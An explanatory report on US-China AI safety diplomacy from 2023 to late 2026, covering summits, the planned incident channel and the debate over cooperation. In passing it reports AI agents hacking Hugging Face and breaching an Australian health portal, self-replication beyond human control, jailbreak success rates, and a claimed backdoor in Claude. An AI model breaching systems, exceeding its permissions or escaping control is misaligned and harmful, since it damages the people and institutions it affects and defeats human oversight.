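# Whether and how rival AI powers should cooperate on safety

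## The two AI powers and their talks so far

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete for military and economic advantage. They also face some of the same dangers from AI. A powerful system may malfunction, a criminal may misuse it, or military use may lead to a conflict that neither government wanted. Their presidents first discussed AI at a summit in November 2023. By the end of November 2026, the two governments had started a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents, but they had not explained how the line would work.

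### The companies and the governments

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose models. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the major American ones, all racing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly a model that can do any intellectual task a person can. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is another major American developer. The Chinese company best known abroad is DeepSeek, whose chatbot competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu also train large models.

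The Chinese firms have far less money. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese companies at about $20 billion. The Chinese firms may also have a different goal. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described China's aim as spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy, with no single end point. Successive American administrations have doubted that this is China's only aim.

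No single American agency is in charge of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the recent talks with China. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he is more hawkish on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favours selling it American chips. Lutnick's department administers the export controls on those chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body for advanced models. The White House has its own Office of Science and Technology Policy. In October 2026 President Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (December 2026), its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead.

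"Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI and does not imply that machines surpass people in everything. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order that replaces the older term.

Bessent's Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng, a vice premier in the State Council, China's cabinet. The commerce ministry has spoken publicly on China's behalf about the talks. Within China, the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the AI services that companies offer to the public. Both governments have assigned the talks to officials who mainly handle trade and finance. These officials have access to the two leaders, but they also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so either side can trade concessions on AI safety for concessions on those issues, or the reverse.

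### What counts as cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a joint declaration to a shared laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides it into coordination and collaboration. In *coordination*, parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but undertook no joint work. In *collaboration*, the parties pursue the goal together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested a model. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have not settled on these meanings, but the distinction helps anyone weighing a rival's offer, because a parallel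 promise exposes much less than shared work does.

Almost everything Washington and Beijing have agreed to on AI so far is coordination. A jointly run incident line would be a modest step towards collaboration.

American and Chinese researchers and companies have cooperated much more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. Most American papers on the subject still have no foreign co-author. Their main example from industry is Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998. A team there introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced the field.

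### Three dangers

Cooperation between the two governments might reduce three dangers. They have different causes, and a measure against one may do nothing about the others.

In *accidents and loss of control*, a developer's own system does damage that nobody ordered, or people can no longer stop it. Roytburg (2026) recalls in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Bucknall and colleagues mention a graver possibility, a system that copies and improves itself without human approval. They suggest that a state with a reliable technique against this could share it, as long as sharing it revealed no commercial or military secrets.

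*Misuse by third parties* means that criminals, terrorists or other non-state actors use a capable model to cause harm. Both states are potential victims. Roytburg writes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026 and suggested a ban on using AI to make biological weapons as the kind of small agreement that every country could accept.

The risk of *military escalation* comes from the two states themselves. An AI system might misjudge what the other side's forces are doing, or act faster than commanders can follow, and the other side might respond in kind. Promises to keep people in charge of weapons address this risk, but they don't protect against terrorists who use chatbots.

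If an uncontrolled AI system in one country broke into a power grid in the other, officials there could easily mistake it at first for a deliberate attack. Much of the interest in an incident line comes from this possibility.

### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. It was the first meeting between the two countries' leaders at which AI was a topic, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, and the two sides authorised talks for the following year.

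Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and then turned the conversation to American export controls.

Former American officials give different reasons for this. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also believes that misalignment and loss of control really did look abstract to them, because China was not chasing AGI as American companies were. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that they were sincere. He thinks Chinese technologists follow American work closely and understand the risks, and that China is behind because it lacks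 computing power, even if it says it chose another path.

If Sullivan is right, an alarming enough demonstration could change Chinese officials' minds, and a renewed offer would be worth making. If Remler is right, their indifference was partly a bargaining position, and they might resume talks mainly to get the chip controls loosened. Both men served in the Biden administration, and a Chinese participant might well describe the Geneva talks differently.

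Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues and the Los Angeles Times both describe the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The agreement covered only the narrowest and most frightening part of military escalation, but it showed that the two governments were still willing to discuss AI after the failure in Geneva. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found them not particularly interested.

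### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit, May 2026

The interest came back in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model and restricted access to it. People across the industry and in government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency line. One senior official said the White House wanted an AI channel like those it already had with China in other fields, but that its form was "yet to be determined".

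This had little support in Washington. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the same newspaper that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI, because most saw a winner-take-all race. A month before the summit, the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. The office did not claim that Beijing had endorsed the campaigns. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes the accusation alongside other disputes from the same weeks, including American sanctions on three Chinese firms over satellite imagery that had helped Iran strike US forces.

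Trump was in China from 13 to 15 May, but it is hard to establish what he and Xi agreed about AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on it. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the two countries' competition over technology. Both can be true if officials confirmed the dialogue separately. AI was a lower priority that week than trade, Taiwan and Iran. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework", a vague description that suggests the leaders agreed on little that was concrete.

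In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two countries would discuss AI before Xi's visit to Washington. These would be their first such talks since Trump returned to office.

### The September talks and the Washington summit

Bessent met He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi arrived. China's commerce ministry afterwards called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reports, although they had already held talks in Geneva. The meeting was part of wider consultations on trade, according to the summary of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The risks discussed included losing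 control of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The Lima agreement had not covered such accidents or misuse by third parties.

The two presidents sounded less alike in public. On 24 September, hours before they met, Trump posted that SI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. Standing beside him later that day, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy, and the White House's own document supports her conclusion.

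The White House released that document, a fact sheet on the visit, late on 25 September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints it, and it has three items on AI:

- The two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for the technologies concerned.
- The two countries established a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange to take place by November 2026.
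- They agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents.

Beijing confirmed the substance but used different wording. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments announced the channel and a decision to speed up separate work on communication in military crises. Reuters reported in September that the Chinese statement called the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, which falls short of agreeing to adopt it.

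The name has no practical importance, but the American text records mutual consent to it while the Chinese text records only polite appreciation, which shows the risk of relying on one government's summary of a joint agreement. A disagreement over what counts as an "incident" would be more serious, and neither side had settled that. Berkowitz (2026) noted at once in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which events would justify using the channel.

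### Shenzhen and after

The fact sheet promised another exchange by November. There is no clear public record that a separate round took place, though officials may have met on AI without announcing it. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue as work that "we have begun", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two sides to trade best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they were still establishing the incident channel. A "US-China Political Dialogue" met in Beijing two days after the speech, but it was a different event. News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) describes a meeting of party representatives, business people and scholars to discuss relations in the Asia-Pacific, with the head of the Chinese Communist Party's International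 Department among the speakers.

Trade talks had moved faster. The Board of Trade, which the same September summit had set in motion, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, China's commerce ministry said.

On 16 November the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries, and the next day Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and did not mention the chip restrictions. Beijing thus kept AI safety separate from export controls, at least on paper, whereas in Geneva,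 by the American account, Chinese officials had used export controls to change the subject.

The sides again described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints both versions. Bessent described a specific understanding about armed force, which would extend Lima beyond nuclear weapons, while Xinhua reported a general appeal by Xi, in words close to those he had used in Washington, and used the term "AI" throughout. Until the governments publish a common text, it is safer to rely on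 Xinhua's more modest version.

Trump went further the next day, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". Two months earlier he had wanted to leave everything exactly where it was, so his rhetoric had clearly changed. KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The incident channel had not visibly advanced either. In September the White House had described an agreement to establish it, but in November The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism and said its scope and operation were still unclear. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, told the newspaper that the test would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements.

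The two presidents planned to meet once more in 2026, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) quotes the September post in which Trump announced this. As of early December, there were no reports that the summit had changed anything on AI.

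## The case for cooperating and the case against

Most of the American and Chinese writers who argued about cooperation in 2026 want the two governments to talk, but hardly any expect a grand bargain. They disagree about the downsides of talks, how much talks can achieve, and how hard each side should press the other in the meantime. Much of the American case for cooperation comes from Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who direct the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment. Two of the main sceptics, Chris McGuire and Daniel Remler, worked on AI policy in the Biden administration and were unimpressed by its talks with China.

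### Dangers that cross borders

Someone could use a capable AI model to engineer a pathogen or attack hospitals on the other side of the world. The government of the country under attack would have had no control over how the developer trained or tested that model. Each government therefore has an interest in the safety of its rival's models as well as its own, and helping the rival test its models properly is one way to protect its own people. Knight and Singer made this argument in an April 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which QOSHE reprints as *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026).

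They cite tests in which the American government compared DeepSeek's R1-0528 with leading American models. The DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often. Standard jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety controls, drew harmful answers from it 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers worked for one of the two rivals and the model dates from 2025, so the exact numbers should carry little weight now. The general point still holds, and it applies to American systems too. According to the American broadcaster VOA, Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there.

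A shared danger gives two governments a reason to cooperate only if both believe in it. In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubts that they do. He writes that American companies think AI may soon improve itself faster than people can follow, while Chinese companies, which have much less computing power, think that moment is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree with their companies. They worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, children's safety and unrest that might threaten the Communist Party. Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown to avert a crisis they do not expect.

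Some Chinese documents suggest otherwise. Knight and Singer note that the safety framework Chinese authorities published in September 2025 covers AI that assists with biological and nuclear weapons and AI that replicates itself beyond human control. In November 2026, two months after Chan wrote, an article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers took it as the journal's own opinion, and the article did not call for slowing down. Chan's picture may be going out of date, but Beijing gives up nothing by publishing a warning in a theory journal, so the article is weak evidence of what Beijing would give up.

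### Misuse that neither state can stop alone

If the US government required every American developer to screen its users and refuse requests about weapons, a criminal could still turn to a Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download. He could run it himself, and no company would see what he asked. China would have the same problem with any capable American model that leaked or that its developer released openly. A safeguard in one country therefore protects people only if the other country has a similar one.

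Dunnmon's *China's AI Heist*, in Foreign Affairs, cites a Stanford study which found that models running on a user's own device could accurately answer 71 percent of queries in 2025, up from 23 percent in 2023. The figure shows how useful a model can be outside its developer's control, though it doesn't measure help with weapons. Washington also can't count on China staying behind. Brundage and Werner argue in *America First Meets Safety First*, in AI Frontiers, that China has enough skilled engineers to build very powerful systems, and that American policy can only delay this.

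Sceptics accept much of this argument. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire writes that a biological weapon in the hands of a non-state actor could be catastrophic for both countries, and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the security centre at Tsinghua University, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

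The reply is that each state can do a good deal on its own. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, favours common testing standards, but part of his plan needs no Chinese consent. The United States could bar cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face from hosting a foreign open-weight model until it passes American safety tests. He also reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed because it fears Americans would use them to attack Chinese networks. If China does so, the danger to Americans falls without an agreement. Neither measure would stop people from using models they had already copied.

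Sheehan (2026), *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, builds on this reply to propose "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces the risks from its own systems, whatever the other does, because its own security requires it, and the most important decisions happen at home. Contact between the two plays a smaller role, helping both do this work better and showing each what the other is doing. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan admits that this approach may not be enough if the technology advances quickly.

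### What a safety method costs to give away

Sheehan's proposal depends on the claim that a country can share some safety knowledge with little harm to itself. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he argues, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it, because the protection they gain from a safer Chinese model outweighs the small help to a competitor. Knight and Singer propose limiting that help by having experts discuss how to look for dangers without revealing what they find. For example, experts could compare ways of organising the teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses, but would withhold the exact prompts that make it misbehave. They point to the Cold War, when American scientists told the Soviet Union about technologies for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

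McGuire argues that Beijing treats a safety dialogue as a chance to get the technology it needs to catch up. Chinese companies are only months behind, he says, and their government cares more about closing that gap than about terrorists using chatbots. As evidence, he cites distillation and the smuggling of American chips. The exchange might also be one-sided, since Knight and Singer themselves say that China lacks America's infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks.

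McGuire's examples are better evidence of motive than of leaks through talks. Cancelling the talks would not stop smugglers or a company that copies a model through its public interface, since neither needs the talks. Some of what the sides might discuss is already public. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, suggests starting from the published investigation of the Hugging Face incident by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research.

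However, Sheehan's figures are invented for illustration, and he concedes that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it. The gap between the two varies a good deal across research areas. Where it looks too small, he would limit the exchange to general discussion of how each side approaches testing, which is safer but less informative.

He also expects knowledge to flow more evenly. Chinese researchers have been inventive with little computing power, and Chinese regulators have registered and tested models for four years without dramatically slowing the industry. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that the research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier safety grew by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers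 had published safety results with any release over the past year.

### Contact and misreading

Xiao (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that governments may find it harder to tell an AI failure from an attack as systems become more autonomous and opaque. A government that distrusts its rival and has little time will tend to assume hostile intent, and may retaliate for an accident. A working communication channel gives it a chance to ask the rival government what happened before responding.

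Sheehan describes a slower kind of misreading. If neither government knows what the other does about safety, each will assume that the other is doing nothing in order to go faster, and will feel it must do the same. Talks can correct this even if the two sides don't trust each other. An official who says that his country takes a risk "very seriously" may be lying, but a few hours of technical questions will usually show whether his side has thought about it. Former American officials gave a more self-interested reason for talks in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, which is that they would let Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

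The obvious weakness is that the other side may not answer. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium points to China's handling of COVID-19 and thinks Beijing might refuse to share what had happened after a major AI incident. A government could also pass off a real attack as an accident. Americans have particular reason to fear this because China has conducted widespread cyber espionage and planted cyberweapons in advance, as China Books Review's *Before parity* notes. In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models to run a largely autonomous espionage campaign.

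These doubts apply mostly to Xiao's argument, because a government has the most reason to lie in a crisis. Sheehan's hopes depend less on honesty and more on who attends the meeting. The Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024 consisted mainly of diplomats, and questioning them would not have shown how well Chinese engineers tested their models.

### Talks as a way to get chips

Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI. McGuire infers that Beijing wants chips more than it wants safety. He argues that a dialogue would let Beijing negotiate with American officials who have chips to offer and would like to announce a success. If they trade chips for promises about safety, China gains computing power and the United States ends up worse off than if it had not taken part. He cites the conduct of the Chinese delegation in Geneva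 as evidence.

Sheehan and Singer agree with him about the trade. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that Washington should reject any exchange of "chips for safety", as it did in 2024. Sheehan adds that safety work needs sustained effort from people who care about it, and that a country that does it as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only to bargain, he would walk away.

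The argument against talks therefore depends on whether American negotiators can refuse to make concessions in exchange for them. They refused in Geneva. Refusing may be harder now that the same officials handle tariffs, chips and AI, but the Trump administration imposed restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that it doesn't feel obliged to make concessions.

The Wire China reports that Sebastian Mallaby, who writes on economics for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in a New York Times op-ed that the controls the United States would be giving up have failed. He said the two countries should negotiate on safety as the superpowers once did on nuclear weapons. McGuire, at the same think tank, thinks the controls have slowed China considerably despite their loopholes. He estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power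 as American firms have.

### Promises without compliance

McGuire also argues that a signed limit on AI would bind the United States but not China. China distrusts arms control and would regard any limit on its AI as arms control. Senior Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some think that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, and nobody could verify a promise about AI.

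He states the claim about China's record in one sentence and lists no breaches, so a reader who doubts it has little to check. The premise about verification is stronger, and Singer concedes part of it by proposing that both countries invest in verification tools they don't yet have.

For now, supporters of cooperation can reply that they are not asking for promises of this kind. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, said that a dialogue should aim for common understanding, with no specific outcomes to negotiate. The September 2026 arrangements fit that description. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* observes that they restrain neither country and have no means of enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent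 to each other. The reply works only because the arrangements are so small that they set no limits for either country to cheat on. It would not help anyone who wanted to cap what either side may build.

McGuire does not object to arrangements of that size. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on the day Trump received Xi in Washington, he called dialogue on the risks "warranted" but an agreement on AI development exceedingly unlikely. He thinks the United States must first widen its lead until Beijing gives up hope of catching up. After the summit he said, according to VOA, that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Palmer (2026) was more pessimistic. *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* had predicted nine days earlier that the two leaders would find no common ground because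 their ideas about the technology differed so deeply, though they did find a little.

### Standing with other countries

Many governments have yet to decide whose AI to adopt and whose rules to follow. China is courting them with a World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 37 member states and won an early endorsement from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. It promises members technology, training and a larger say over the rules. Remler fears that countries that train their engineers and run their data centres on Chinese technology will become politically dependent on China. He thinks China has also used safety talks to win over undecided governments, by presenting American export controls as the main obstacle to cooperation and itself as the defender of the developing world.

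Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, make a related complaint about Chinese diplomacy at the United Nations. Julian Gewirtz, who formerly handled China at the U.S. National Security Council, provides some support. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first rebuffed Biden's proposal for AI talks, then changed its mind when it saw that the world expected leadership from the two most powerful countries and that talks had little downside. On this account, prestige was one of Beijing's reasons for taking part.

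Refusing to talk would not take that prestige away. Beijing founded its organisation during the two years when the governments held no official AI talks, and much of its appeal comes from the strong models that Chinese developers give away rather than from diplomacy. A government can run these models on its own machines and adapt them to its own language. About 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one, according to the Trivium podcast. An American refusal would also make it easier for Beijing to say that Washington was the obstacle. Remler therefore proposes that the United States make these countries a better offer, with priority access to technology and finance for those that accept common safety measures.

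### Whether safety can stay apart from competition

Knight and Singer want a narrow conversation about global risks that continues however the wider relationship changes. The Korea Times column likewise says that the talks must be kept separate from the economic contest. Remler is now at the Center for a New American Security, where he wrote *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the dangers of China's advanced AI. In a Foreign Affairs essay of November 2026, which Arab48 summarises, he calls this separation a fantasy. He argues that any dialogue about AI risks is part of the strategic contest, and that Beijing has gained an advantage by understanding this sooner than Washington did. He says the United States should treat the talks as part of the competition and increase the pressure on China outside them.

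The two sides mean somewhat different things by separation. Sheehan and Singer mean that negotiators should not trade chips for safety. McGuire agrees, and also insists that a dialogue deal exclusively with safety. Remler means that the talks will affect the contest whatever is on the agenda, because third countries are watching and each side learns about the other. These views are compatible, since an adviser could keep chips off the agenda, as Sheehan wants, and still plan for the talks' effect on Brazil or Indonesia, as Remler would.

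They do conflict over what each government should do outside the talks. Xiao asks both to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue, because technical experts need a minimum of political calm. Remler and McGuire recommend more pressure. The Shenzhen meeting was a small test of this. It went ahead despite the new chip restrictions, though the restrictions may have prevented something outsiders can't see, such as a technical working group that Beijing decided not to offer.

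Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* shares Remler's view that separation will fail but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that "surgical collaboration" between enemies won't keep anyone safe for long, and that the two countries will need deep economic, scientific and cultural ties, partly because these reveal things that no formal inspection would. Building them would mean reversing most of recent American policy, and the Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting that. In Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*, Bessent maintains that cooperation is necessary and has to coexist with strategic competition.

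### How it looks from Beijing

Jake Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap, and Chinese writers openly explain why. They argue that the United States is ahead and its official plans aim to keep it there, so an equal limit on both countries would freeze an unequal position. Washington has already used national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and it could use AI safety the same way. The Korea Times reported that a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV warned before the September talks that they might become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In a July speech, Xi called for human control of AI and also objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

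A scholar at Fudan University developed the argument in the state-run Global Times in October. If Americans feel secure only while nobody can challenge them, he wrote, they will treat China's progress as a threat in itself, and may then use the language of arms control to "package unilateral constraints". He argued that China would respond by building up its own capacity, which Washington would see as a new threat. He noted that the Department of Homeland Security had just ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems.

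American writing offers plenty of support for these suspicions. McGuire has written that Washington should use export controls to convince Beijing that it can't catch up, and then negotiate. In his September essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei asked for China's cooperation and for continued limits on its chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by speaking of fearmongering, and that the Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Schaefer thinks such reactions look more dismissive than they are. In her view, China takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

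Some Americans also distrust their own companies' motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI War". The magazine argues that this message serves the executives who promote it.

The Chinese argument is strongest against caps on development, because the trailing side would lose more from them. It is much weaker against the measures now under discussion. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches burdens both countries equally, and a hotline for reporting accidents leaves China's companies free to catch up. The Fudan scholar seems to accept this, since he lists measures that could apply equally to both countries, including incident reporting, emergency channels and tests for agents that exceed their permissions.

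### The distillation accusations

The accusation that most hardened American opinion in 2026 concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) describes this as part of a familiar pattern of Chinese industrial policy, in which Beijing takes foreign technology, subsidises its own producers and then floods the world market.

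The White House had made its accusation in April, and the dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close enough to the best American models to shock Silicon Valley. According to Xiao, officials and commentators in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models, and Bessent then suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

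The public evidence is weaker than the language of the accusations suggests. MacCarthy writes that American authorities "accepted and amplified" reports from the industry. The companies behind such reports compete with the firms they accuse and hold the records of who used their models and what they asked. MacCarthy also reports that Chinese researchers and company experts widely use American models through proxies abroad, although the American companies don't officially allow it, and that Chinese authorities have tolerated this. Such access gives developers an opportunity to train their own models on the answers, but it doesn't show that a particular developer trained a particular model that way.

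A similar writing style in two models would not prove it either, because the internet is full of text from American chatbots and any developer may have collected some. Account records that trace millions of systematic questions to one company would be better proof, if someone other than the accuser examined them.

Even if the copying were proven, it would still be unclear how much it mattered. The Free Press grants that Chinese success is partly due to real ingenuity. It also says that distillation is acceptable when the model's owner agrees, and that Apple pays Google for permission to distil Gemini for its assistant, Siri. The American complaint is therefore about consent. The Chinese replies are mostly about American motives and the fairness of a ban. ABC News reports that Beijing has accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly, and Schaefer describes a newer Chinese argument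 that forbidding distillation is itself an unfair trade practice.

China is also suspicious of American models. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of flaws that would permit American surveillance. Neither describes technical evidence for the claim, so outsiders should treat it as cautiously as the American claim.

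### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Estimates of the gap between the two countries' models differ widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at roughly two to three months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests, and McGuire's September estimate is six months to a year. The size of the gap affects how risky cooperation is, because a leaked method worth two months matters more when the whole lead is three. A neutral tester could narrow the range of estimates by giving both countries' best models the same unpublished questions, which developers can't have trained them to answer.

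Researchers could also measure how much capability a safety method gives away by applying it to a freely available model and recording the change in both safety and ability. This would replace Sheehan's invented percentages with real ones, at least for the methods that people propose to share.

Anyone could test the fear that talks lead to looser chip controls by using public records to compare the dates of export decisions and meetings. The November restrictions are evidence against it, but they are only one case, and a few more rounds of talks would provide more evidence.

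Chinese leaders' beliefs are harder to establish, since leaders can give speeches without acting on them. Better evidence would be regulators in Beijing holding back a valuable model because it had failed a safety test, or more than half of the leading developers publishing their test results. Sending engineers to the next round of talks would be a smaller sign. Nobody will know whether Beijing would report an accident until one happens, though a drill on the planned incident line would show whether anyone answers.

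Other disagreements would remain even if all these results came in. An American who fears a Chinese lead more than an AI accident may reasonably refuse to share a safety method that makes both countries safer but helps China slightly, while someone who fears an accident more will share it. The Fudan scholar says that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology, whereas McGuire starts from the aim of preserving America's lead. No test of a model can show which of them is right, or whether an equal cap is fair when the two sides start from unequal positions.

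Some questions that sound factual contain a judgement of this kind. Zilan Qian studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes a trip to Washington on which several people told her that the United States should get further ahead of China and could then slow down. She asked them how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

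## How a race changes each side's incentives

Two rival governments are both safer if they both hold back on AI, but if only one does, it falls behind. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the two countries will intensify as AGI gets closer, which would make it harder for either to risk holding back.

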